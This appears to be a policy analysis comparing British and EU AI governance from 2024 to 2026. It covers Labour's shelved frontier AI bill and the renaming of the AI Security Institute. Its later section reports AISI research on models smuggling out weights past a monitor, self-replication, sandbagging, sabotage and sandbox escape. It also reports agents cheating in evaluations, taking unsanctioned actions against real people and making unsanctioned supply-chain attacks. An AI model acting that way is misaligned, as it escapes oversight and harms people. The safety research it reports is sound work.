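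*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares lists of risks more systematically, though it doesn't cover Britain. It extracts risk categories from government policies in the EU, the US and China and maps them onto each other. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), which builds on that work, reports seven categories shared by all three, including automated decision-making, unsafe autonomous operation, privacy violations and discrimination. Few people would conclude from this that the three framed AI in the same way, so a hazard's appearance on both the British and the EU lists is weak evidence that their framings are converging.

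Computational studies often use topic models, programs that group passages by their vocabulary or meaning. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) combines a topic model with close reading of EU policies. It also reviews earlier studies, including one that grouped 12 national AI strategies by their priorities and another that found significant differences between Chinese, EU and American policy. The 12 strategies were among the earliest available and focused on leadership in AI, so a sample like that would have made most governments look more interested in innovation than in risk.

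The best evidence of change over time covers only the EU. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) identifies 100 topic labels in EU documents from 2018 to 2025. The emphasis shifts from trustworthy and ethical AI to enforcement, risk classification and technical compliance. The kind of document also changed, so the shift may not reflect a change in how the EU understands AI. The early texts were ethical guidelines by an expert group, and the later ones were the AI Act and the guidance on applying it. A law is likely to contain more about compliance than a set of ethical principles, even if the drafters of both hold the same values.

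Research on other questions offers a better design. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 to see how politicians talk about AI and work. They used a language model, with checks on its accuracy, to code diagnoses (whether AI is a threat or an opportunity for workers) separately from responses. Support for adoption and investment made up 55.2% of the responses, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation for workers 2.3%. A study of Britain and the EU would need a similar split between diagnosis and response.

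Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely to present AI as an opportunity, and opposition parties as a threat, after allowing for party family, country and year. In Britain, Labour moved from opposition into government in July 2024, so comparing its speeches from 2023 and 2026 would partly measure the effect of taking office.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) coded individual legal and policy provisions, instead of speeches, on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. The 20 jurisdictions, which include the EU, host no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Governments had agreed much more on which subjects to cover than on whether to compel compliance. The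 study also recorded confirmed absences as data, which partly addresses Entman's worry about omissions.

The prominence of a risk is harder to code, but a rough scale exists. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on an MIT project that scored more than 1,000 documents from one to three on how well they covered each of 24 types of risk. Good coverage required clear, specific references and several sentences of description, so a passing mention of loss of control would score lower than a detailed treatment. Researchers could apply the same scale to British and EU texts.

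### An invented example

The following figures are invented. Suppose a researcher takes comparable sets of British and EU texts for each of two years and sorts every passage about risk into one of four categories. The numbers are percentages of the text. The last row is a third text, such as an American strategy.

| Invented text | Security misuse | Loss of control | Rights | Economic or social harm |
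|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain 2023 | 45 | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| EU 2023 | 10 | 5 | 55 | 30 |
| Britain 2026 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| EU 2026 | 30 | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Third text | 65 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

A simple measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D = ½ × (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|)

The distance between two profiles is the share of one side's text that would have to change category to match the other's. It runs from 0 for identical profiles to 100 for profiles with nothing in common, and is half the sum of the differences in each category. In 2023 the differences between Britain and the EU are 35, 20, 45 and 10, so the distance is 55. In 2026 they are 30, 5, 30 and 5, so the distance falls to 35 and the two have converged by the sigma measure.

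The same formula measures how far each side moved from its own starting point. The EU moved 30 points, which brought it closer to Britain. Britain moved 15, and its further move towards security widened the gap by 10 points. If Britain had stood still, the distance in 2026 would have been 25.

Britain's distance from the third text falls from 20 to 10, and the EU's from 60 to 35. Both have moved towards it, as we would expect if they were moving in parallel. But the EU has also moved towards Britain, as we would expect if it had adopted British ideas. The distances fit both explanations, largely because the third text resembled the British one from the start, so moving towards one usually meant moving towards the other.

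Among the individual categories, the third text differs most clearly from Britain on loss of control. The EU rose from 5% to 15% in that category, passing the third text's 10% and moving toward Britain's 20%. A change of that size would be weak evidence in practice, but it suggests looking at the hazards that Britain stresses and the supposed third position does not. The researcher would then need evidence beyond the percentages, such as whether EU officials cited British tests or American pressure when they changed their text.

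Shares alone also cannot establish that new concerns have displaced old ones, because a topic's share can fall just because officials wrote more about other things. If the EU's 2023 text was 100 pages long, it had 55 pages on rights. Those same 55 pages would make up 35% of a text of about 157 pages. The EU's share for rights could therefore have dropped by 20 percentage points without the loss of a single page on rights.

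### Where real comparisons go wrong

The choice of baseline can decide the result. A researcher who tracks British framing from the white paper of March 2023, which dealt largely with everyday harms, will find a sharp turn towards security afterwards, while one who starts with the Bletchley summit eight months later will find continuity. Holzinger demonstrates the same problem with data on 40 environmental policies in 24 countries. Average convergence was 0.10 on a scale from zero to one in the 1970s and 0.37 in the 1990s, so someone who studied only one decade would have misjudged the whole period.

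Whether two governments appear to be converging can depend on how we count cases where neither has a policy yet. Holzinger found that the overall similarity of countries' environmental policies rose from 0.03 in 1970 to 0.65 in 2000 if two countries without a given policy counted as dissimilar, but fell from 0.82 to 0.74 if they counted as similar. In 2021 neither Britain nor the EU had rules designed for general-purpose models. Treating that as agreement would make everything since then look like divergence, even though both have started to pay close attention to such models. The end of 2024 is a safer baseline, because by then both had said a good deal about them.

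Two policies that are already the same cannot converge further, and Holzinger found that ignoring this limit lowered her estimate for the 1990s from 0.51 to 0.35. The British and EU lists of hazards already overlapped in 2024, so if they have hardly converged since, that may be because the lists had few differences left. Differences in thresholds, or in how much attention each hazard gets, leave more room for convergence.

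Comparing a law with a speech can also mislead, and it is an easy mistake to make because the EU has an AI Act and Britain does not. Legislators negotiate a statute line by line and must define whom it binds, while a minister can give a speech about a single danger without addressing the others. It is fairer to compare a minister's speech with a commissioner's, or AISI's list of research priorities with the risks in the EU's code of practice. The second comparison is still imperfect, because the code is tied to a law, whereas AISI's priorities bind nobody.

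Pollitt (2001), in *Clarifying Convergence*, warns against picking a few quotations at random and building a grand interpretation on them. He recommends deciding in advance which organisations or documents matter for the question, then reading all the relevant material. For Britain and the EU, this would mean including AISI's work on bias and the Commission's statements on weapons, even though neither fits the usual view of how its side frames AI risk.

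Two governments can also use the same word to mean different things, as Britain and the EU do with "security". In the invented figures, a careless coder might have put every passage containing the word into the first category. If all of Britain's 60% turned out to concern attackers and all of the EU's 30% foreign suppliers, coding the two separately would raise the 2026 distance from 35 to 65. If the 2023 texts had used the word only for attackers, the apparent convergence would become a divergence.

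Whether two governments appear to be converging also depends on the level of detail. Houlihan imagines three countries whose spending on youth sport is becoming more alike, but the money once came from the education budget in all three and now comes from three different ministries. Their spending has converged while their sources of funding have diverged. Similarly, two governments can both test frontier models but test them for different things, or with different consequences for the company.

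Finally, governments do not always do what they say. Pollitt separates four stages of convergence: more people talk about the same idea, governments adopt it, organisations change how they work, and results become more alike. Convergence at one stage need not carry over to the next. A researcher who looked only at announcements would have counted Italy's citizen's charter as convergence with Britain. Italy launched the charter in 1993, two years after Britain launched its own, but had to relaunch it in 1995, and in a 1998 survey most Italians could not remember having heard of it.

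Houlihan suggests judging whether a government means what it says by how senior the speaker is, how often others repeat the aim, and how precise the target is. He puts most weight on whether the government commits resources and how quickly it acts. By that standard, Britain's commitment to testing models, which came with an institute and staff, counts for more than Labour's unfulfilled promise of binding rules.

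### Six tests for Britain and the EU

These tools suggest six tests for the changes since 2024:

1. Compare documents of the same kind, and take the end of 2024 as the baseline. An earlier document can show whether an apparent change has older roots.
2. Record the problem, cause, value at stake and remedy separately, along with anything that one side leaves out. Agreement on a hazard is not yet agreement on why it matters.
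3. Check whether a new concern has displaced an old one, for instance through a withdrawn proposal or a dropped duty.
4. Find out which side moved, and compare both with American policy. The most informative hazards are those on which British and American policy differ.
5. Look for the cause. Borrowed tests and shared research between London and Brussels point to convergence. Similar concessions to foreign pressure, or to the same companies, point to parallel movement.
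6. Set the words beside the instruments and the conduct of officials, including money spent, staff hired and legal powers used. If these give different answers, as they easily may, each answer should stand on its own, without averaging them into a single verdict.

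## What Labour kept and what it changed in British AI policy

Before winning the July 2024 general election, Labour promised to put Britain's dealings with frontier AI companies on a legal footing. Two years later, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, the government still relied on voluntary testing. But ministers had begun to give different reasons for caring about AI, and they were putting money and parliamentary time into other areas of AI policy.

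### The promise

Labour promised in its manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. The first promise covered only a few developers and left out the employers, banks and hospitals that use AI, so the law firm Bird & Bird, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, judged the EU's AI Act "far broader".

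In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, had proposed a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their testing data. According to the newsletter Transformer, he also said Labour would put AISI on "a statutory footing", and the resulting law would probably formalise companies' existing voluntary promises. Labour therefore accepted the Conservatives' account of the danger and kept the institute they had set up to study it, but wanted to place legal obligations on companies.

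The commitment weakened within weeks. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the Prime Minister's Office set out the government's programme for the coming session of Parliament and said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. In *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (2026), Joe Jones of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this "somewhat more tentative" than the manifesto. The official text names a bill in brackets after most of the planned laws, but not after the sentence on AI. That sentence comes straight after employment rights in a passage about growth and wealth creation, far from the passages on terrorism and defence.

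### How the bill slipped

Kyle said on 26 July 2024 that the government "remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation", according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025). The first reported delay came early in 2025, when anonymous Labour sources said ministers would hold the bill back until at least the summer to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, feared the same. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) also attributed the delay to geopolitics.

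In public, ministers gave a different reason. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords on 29 April that the government was still refining its proposals to make them proportionate, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament. He expected a consultation later that year. By 2 July the government was only "looking at the case for legislation", he wrote in an answer published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He had been asked about advanced general intelligence and superintelligence, but wrote about "security risks" and AI's opportunities.

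On 21 July, Vallance told the Lords that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He also described a wider bill than the one in the manifesto. Existing regulators would still do most of the regulating, but the government was now considering "an AI Bill that would go across", and the consultation would be about that bill. A wider bill was bound to take longer, because every extra subject brings in more departments and more opponents.

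Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, but there was still no consultation, which City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* criticised. In November Baroness Lloyd, another technology minister, told peers she could not confirm the timing of any bill, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). On 3 December Onwurah asked Kendall for a yes or no. Kendall said she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill", and Onwurah replied, "That sounds like a no", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

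Kendall's answer is odd given the manifesto, because Labour had never promised an all-encompassing bill. A law covering only a handful of developers would itself have been a specific measure. Ministers widened the bill in July, which let them reject it in December for being too wide without explaining what was wrong with the narrow version.

Two weeks later, Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, went further. "AI is already regulated in the UK", he wrote in another answer (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), listing data protection, competition, equality and sector rules. The Conservatives had said much the same in 2023. The list is a reasonable reply to concerns about biased hiring software but a poor one to concerns about loss of control, since Parliament wrote none of those laws with that risk in mind.

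The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, does not mention AI, but it includes a Regulating for Growth Bill meant to reduce "the burden of unnecessary regulation" (UK government, *The King's Speech 2026*, 2026). Lewis Silkin (2026) found in the accompanying notes that the bill's "sandboxing powers" for trying out new products would cover AI. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* that companies could test AI tools with fewer safeguards, and that some critics feared Parliament would have less chance to scrutinise the changes. Ministers had moved from planning new requirements for AI developers in 2024 to planning to relax existing requirements for businesses trying out AI in 2026.

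Labour went much further in keeping its promise on deepfakes. Kendall told MPs in July 2026 that the government had passed "a whole range of new legislation" on intimate deepfakes, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records. So Labour was able to legislate on AI where the harm was familiar and the victims were easy to identify.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

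Labour moved much faster on its plans for growth. The government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Rishi Sunak's government organise the Bletchley summit, wrote it. Ministers agreed to take forward all 50 of his recommendations, most of which were about building and using AI. Clifford wanted at least twenty times as much public computing capacity by 2030, "AI growth zones" where data centres would get planning permission and electricity sooner, and much wider use of AI in public services.

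Clifford discussed risk largely as something that could hold back adoption. People will not use systems they distrust, so he recommended continued support for AISI and for companies that check whether AI products work as promised. He regarded Britain's light regulation as an advantage worth keeping. He proposed requiring regulators to report every year on how they had helped AI-driven growth in their sectors. He suggested that if they proved too cautious, ministers should consider a central body with a higher tolerance for risk, which could license trials that sector rules would otherwise prevent. The sandboxing powers of 2026 look like a milder version of this idea.

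The 2023 white paper set out five principles for regulators to apply, beginning with safety. Clifford's plan made regulators answerable for growth as well. This changed what the government asked of them, though it required no new regulator or AI law.

Kyle argued that growth depended on managing AI's risks. In the February 2025 statement that renamed AISI, he wrote that the plan would bring "a new era of prosperity", but added: "None of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He also continued to warn about extreme risks, telling the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", according to City AM.

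The emphasis shifted further under Kendall. Asked for her top three priorities in December 2025, she told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that growth was "No. 1", followed by better public services, and then by children's safety online and workers' skills. She had a fiscal reason to put growth first, since official forecasters, she said, had just cut their estimate of British productivity by 0.3% and thought AI might restore 0.2%.

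In July 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Kendall for her most significant achievements. She began with a £500 million sovereign AI fund and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. She said AI was now the engine "not just of economic power but of hard power", and that Britain needed "greater leverage and sovereign control". She then named the ban on social media for under-16s and her work for women in science and technology. Frontier safety was in neither list. That doesn't prove she neglected it, since the sessions covered her whole department, which included AISI. But the committee had asked her similar questions seven months earlier, so the new language of power and control probably reflects more than a different occasion.

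It also brings British talk of security closer to the EU's worry about foreign suppliers. In December Kendall had told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that sovereign capability meant, among other things, having enough data centres in Britain to avoid depending on other countries for anything critical.

### Closeness to Washington

Labour wanted both more British control over AI and American investment. On 18 September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit, the British and American governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear power. American investment pledges accompanied it. The two governments agreed to cooperate on AI research and pro-innovation policies. The deal also made AISI, which was founded to warn of dangerous models, part of a trade relationship through an agreement to link it with its American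 counterpart.

The US government suspended the deal in December 2025 out of frustration with wider trade talks, and the disputes over digital tax and online safety that Kirkwood describes continued into 2026.

American pressure explains less about the missing AI bill than it first appears to, since ministers pressed on with a social media ban that falls mainly on American companies. The fear of losing access to new AI models fits the record somewhat better. A social network that leaves Britain gives up its British users and the advertising money they bring in, whereas an AI company loses little by delaying one model for a few months. However, this is an inference from what ministers did, and in 2025 they publicly blamed the bill's delay on the need to get the proposals right.

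### What Burnham inherited and reorganised

Starmer's government gave the Lords its last account of its AI policy on 16 July 2026. Starmer resigned four days later, and Burnham took office the same day, as Frayer (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister*. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister began with economic benefits, sovereign capability and the growth bill before turning to AISI. One peer objected that AISI could not compel companies to engage with it. The minister replied that the government would legislate where it needed to, and that the best approach was "context-specific regulation". The Conservatives had also described their policy as a "context-specific framework", with "voluntary measures on developers". Lewis Silkin had contrasted that description with Labour's manifesto to show how far apart the parties were.

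Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created in 2023. Its work on AI went to three places, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* and Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*:

- The Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI. A new AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI sit alongside them in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.
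- The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over AI adoption and preparedness, along with frontier and emerging technologies.
- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took over online safety, the Government Digital Service and a unit that develops AI tools for government.

Burnham promoted Narayan, who had written that AI was already regulated. Narayan became minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, with the right to attend Cabinet. Kyle, Kendall and Vallance all left the government, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). They included the two ministers who had spoken for the bill in 2024 and 2025.

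AISI is now closer to the prime minister, which could give its warnings more weight. But in its fact sheet, the UK government presents the transfer as part of a "step change" in the civil service's use of AI, and the taskforce is there to pursue "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation", with no mention of risk in either case.

The reorganisation also separated officials who study dangerous models from those who deal with harmful content online. They had shared a department and a secretary of state, who could weigh one problem against the other. Ball thinks AI policy may now be spread too thinly for anyone to manage it, and finds it unclear how much of it Narayan oversees. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had opposed breaking up a department that had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up. Two weeks after the announcement, Onwurah's committee still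 did not know where many of the teams would go, according to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*.

### Narayan's argument from copyright

Narayan argued against a bill on superintelligence at Labour's autumn 2026 conference, where Burnham promised to seek a global code on AI. Narayan cited the shortage of energy and data centres, as well as copyright law, which he said already made it "illegal to develop a frontier large language model based on the transformer architecture", the design behind today's chatbots. Breese asked two lawyers about this claim.

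John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers may train a model on material they own or have a licence to use. If they copy other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the copying is probably not a crime. A company with enough money to buy licences, or to settle claims afterwards, could therefore go ahead with training.

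Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the closest thing to a test case, in which the picture agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of copying its photographs to train an image generator. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and dropped that part of the claim. British copyright law is of little help against a model trained in California, where most of the models that worry AISI come from. Labour's manifesto promise covered the companies developing the most powerful models, and hardly any of them train those models in Britain.

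Narayan's argument is weakened further because Labour had been trying to remove both of his barriers. The growth zones exist to bring data centres and electricity to Britain. Clifford had recommended looser copyright rules for AI training, and the government favoured a change of that kind until March 2026, when it conceded that neither the creative industries nor the technology industry supported its proposals. Ministers who had seen copyright and scarce electricity as protection against superintelligence would have been more reluctant to weaken that protection, so the argument looks more like a justification that Narayan found afterwards.

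### Did the reasons change while the instruments stayed the same?

In October 2026 Labour still relied largely on Sunak's instruments: sector regulators, a testing institute without legal powers, and voluntary access to models. It also described the dangers much as Sunak's government had. Kyle's warnings about weapons and loss of control were similar to those in the Bletchley documents.

The main change was in what ministers feared. At Bletchley they had talked mostly about the harm advanced AI might do to people. By 2026 they talked at least as much about the growth Britain would miss if it adopted AI too slowly, and the leverage it would lack if other countries owned the technology. A government that fears missing out on AI will see a new duty on developers as a drawback, even if it still believes their models are dangerous.

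Ritchie points out that in 2024 the case for Labour's promise rested heavily on abilities AI might one day have, whereas by August 2026 systems powerful enough to need their own regulation had arrived. If ministers had been deciding mainly on their view of the danger, the bill should have become more urgent, but it became less likely.

Part of the change was a return to an older policy. Growth was the first objective of the Conservative white paper of March 2023, and Labour's position in 2026 is close to that document with AISI added. Labour seems to have moved a long way only when its position is compared with the Bletchley summit, eight months after the white paper. Two changes are new by either comparison. Ministers planned binding duties for frontier developers and then dropped them, and they began to treat dependence on foreign AI as a danger in its own right. Both changes bring Britain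 closer to the EU as Csernatoni describes it, where competitiveness and self-reliance have gained ground at the expense of regulation. Neither suggests that British ministers had come to see AI risk as the drafters of the AI Act did.

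## From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that its work "won't change". That was largely true of its research on weapons, hacking and loss of control, but ministers changed the edges of its remit by adding ordinary crime and excluding bias.

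### What Kyle announced

The UK government said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on problems such as using AI to make sexual images of children. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

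The press release left out loss of control, but Kyle included it in his speech the same day, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He called such a loss catastrophic and said AISI's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". He also reported their findings that models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and that the safeguards of every model AISI tested were vulnerable to evasion. But he assured companies that the tests were "not a barrier to market access", so even an alarming result would have no legal consequences.

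Ten days later Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee. He warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people (Kyle, 2025). He also told her that the government would deal with bias through other work in his department. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported work on reducing discrimination by AI systems, and a programme on AI assurance was meant to help the whole economy adopt AI safely.

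Kyle was inconsistent about whether the focus on security was new. In the press release, protection from national security threats and crime would "become founding principles" of British AI policy "from today". In his statement to the UK Parliament on 24 February, national security would "continue to be a driving principle", and the new name reflected priorities AISI's staff "have always focussed on". In a video report by Brooksl, he told an interviewer that he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, likewise said that it had concentrated on security from the start, which would mean that the old name was misleading.

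Others saw a bigger change. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described a "significant shift" in AISI's mission, which would now be to counter cyber threats. MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described the role as broader, because AISI would look at fraud and child sexual abuse as well as existential risks. Adam Beaumont, who became AISI's director later that year, used different words from Kyle's, writing in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that AISI had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

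### What AISI published before and after

The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts from roughly the year before the renaming and 72 from then until late October 2026. As a rough check, the table sorts these posts by main subject, judged from their titles and summaries. It leaves out posts about testing methods, software, partnerships, AISI itself and tests that covered several dangers at once.

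| Main subject | February 2024 to February 2025 (25 posts) | March 2025 to October 2026 (72 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and alignment | 1 | 17 |
| Hacking and cyber defence | 1 | 9 |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 2 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 8 |
| Bias or discrimination | 0 | 0 |

Some posts fit more than one row, so small differences between rows mean little. The number of posts is also an imperfect measure of effort. AISI withholds details of its work on dual-use science (research that could help make medicines or weapons), so the low count for chemistry and biology does not indicate how much work it does in those fields.

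Still, these numbers are weak evidence of an institute devoted to cyber threats. Posts on loss of control grew from one to nearly a quarter of the total. All nine posts on hacking and cyber defence date from 2026, a year or more after the renaming, by which time models had become much better at hacking. Crime is the only subject in the table that follows the announcement closely. Within months, AISI described how it would track criminal misuse, and it later published its approach to AI-generated child sexual abuse material and a way to measure how far models help with fraud.

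### Loss of control

The AI Security Institute's first post under its new name, on 11 March 2025, set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. In May it published a fuller plan, *Our Research Agenda*, in which loss of control takes up more space than crime.

One team studies which abilities a model would need to escape its operators' control. The team breaks a large ability, such as a model's ability to copy itself across the internet, into smaller ones and tests each separately. Its benchmark for self-replication has 50 tasks. In one evaluation, the model has to smuggle out the weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine how it behaves) while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it. The team also looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test to hide what it can do. If testers miss this, they could report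 a dangerous model as harmless.

Another team works on control, meaning restrictions and monitoring that would keep people safe even if a model had harmful aims. It builds imitations of AI companies' internal computer systems, because a model working in the real ones might have access to sensitive code and a chance to sabotage safety research. A third team works on alignment, or giving models the aims their makers intend. Less than three months after Kyle opened his Munich speech by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists", the AI Security Institute was planning how to keep AI systems honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence".

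Grants follow the same pattern. By February 2026 the Alignment Project, a coalition assembled by AISI, had £27 million for alignment research and had chosen its first 60 projects. Not all of this money was AISI's own, but AISI's earlier scheme for research on AI's effects across society had made 20 awards of at most £200,000 each, which would come to no more than £4 million. Kanishka Narayan, then the junior AI minister, cited the alignment money in a written answer in March 2026, according to Hansard. He said AISI was studying both whether models could evade human control and how prone they were to act against their makers' intentions.

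In 2026 AISI tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, whether they could break out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment), and how well companies' internal monitoring would catch models doing either. It found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. During one of these evaluations, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI then had to investigate and disclose the incident.

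The renaming probably didn't cause this growth. Models that can work alone for long periods give researchers much more to study than the chatbots of 2023 did, and the institute might have published a very similar list under its old name. But the record is evidence against the idea that the focus on "security" displaced work on loss of control.

### Effects on society, and the missing work on bias

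When the Conservatives founded AISI in 2023, its work on society was to cover privacy harms, biased outputs and damage to trust in institutions. Under Labour, AISI kept the broad subject but changed what it included. The May 2025 agenda has two parts on society:

- **Societal resilience**, which AISI described as a new activity for 2025. Its examples include overreliance on AI, markets destabilised by interacting agents, changes in the labour market, and failures of AI inside critical infrastructure.
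- **Human influence**, which covers manipulation, deception and the one-sided emotional bonds that people form with chatbots.

Much of the resulting research has little to do with security in the ordinary sense. AISI ran a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science* in December 2025. It also examined whether chatbots misinform voters, whether the phrasing of a question makes a model more likely to flatter the user, and how much AI speeds up common tasks at work. Readers might have expected AISI to drop such subjects when it was renamed in February 2025.

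Bias had disappeared as a main topic of AISI's posts before Kyle's announcement. AISI published its experiment on careers advice in February 2024, and none of the posts it listed between then and the renaming was mainly about bias. The announcement therefore ended very little visible work, but it turned a low priority into an exclusion. Researchers who wanted to repeat the careers experiment on a newer model would now have to explain why it belonged in their remit.

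When comparing Britain with the EU, how easily each body's remit can be changed matters more than AISI's new name. The AI Office could drop fundamental rights only if legislators changed the AI Act, whereas a British minister could take bias out of AISI's remit with a press release and a speech.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report and later tests

In December 2025 AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of what it had learned. By then it had tested more than 30 models, up from 16 in March. Before then it had shared its results "primarily" within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, although it had published some evaluations with its American counterpart in 2024.

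The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which accompanied the overview, lists the overview's main areas as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. Crime, the main addition of February 2025, is not among them. Ten months of work on crime may not have produced enough to include, since the overview drew on two years of tests, most of which AISI had designed for other purposes.

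AISI had not listed a second edition by late October 2026. It released results one at a time instead, and many of them concerned hacking:

- It ran seven language models on two simulated computer networks to see how far each could carry a long attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end.
- The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and the doubling had become faster.
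- Two leading open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The last result is relevant to Kyle's promise in Munich that AISI would test models wherever they came from. Both of the open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese, and so is Kimi K3, which AISI assessed with its American counterpart in July 2026. In this case the announcement did lead to action, which supports AISI's claim that it is more than a service for American companies.

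### Critics and defenders

Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute feared that the partnership with the defence laboratory would let AI systems into military use without enough scrutiny. She argued that frontier models have security flaws of their own and that adversaries could extract sensitive data used to train them. She thought the evaluators should be independent and "insulated from industry partnerships".

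Kyle partly answered the question about defence when he said the partnership would assess the dual-use scientific abilities of frontier AI. That means assessing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, not whether the armed forces should buy it. Outsiders can't confirm this because AISI publishes so little about dual-use science, but nothing it has published looks like a certificate for a military system.

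Her argument about independence is harder to answer. On the day of the renaming, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on using AI in public services. AISI has since added partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and calls itself an "independent technical partner to labs". It has a reason to soften its criticism of these companies if it hopes for access to their future models.

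AISI's defenders can point to serious faults it has found in its partners' products. Beaumont reports that AISI's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models had. The partnerships haven't stopped AISI from publishing critical findings, but the larger problem is that a company can refuse to take part.

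On bias, Kyle argued that AISI's staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not decide what counts as discrimination. He had a point, because people disagree about what makes an output unfair. But the careers experiment needed no official definition of discrimination, since the researchers changed what the model knew about a teenager's parents, measured how its advice changed, and left readers to judge. Kyle also answered that his department was working on bias elsewhere. That answer is weaker for the most advanced models, because a challenge fund for tackling bias is a poor substitute for a team with access to models before release. In September 2026, MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights credited the government with steps on national security but found serious gaps in the protection of people's rights (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

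Anyone who judged British policy by AISI's new name and the press release would underestimate how much AISI worries about loss of control. In the release, Kyle spoke of protecting citizens from people who would use AI against them. Loss of control can happen without anyone misusing a model, so it fits the old name better than the new one.

### Staff, access and place in government

AISI took on 23 researchers in its first months and had a technical team of more than 30 by May 2024. A year later it called itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call it "highly effective" and note that it attracted technical experts to government despite paying less than companies do.

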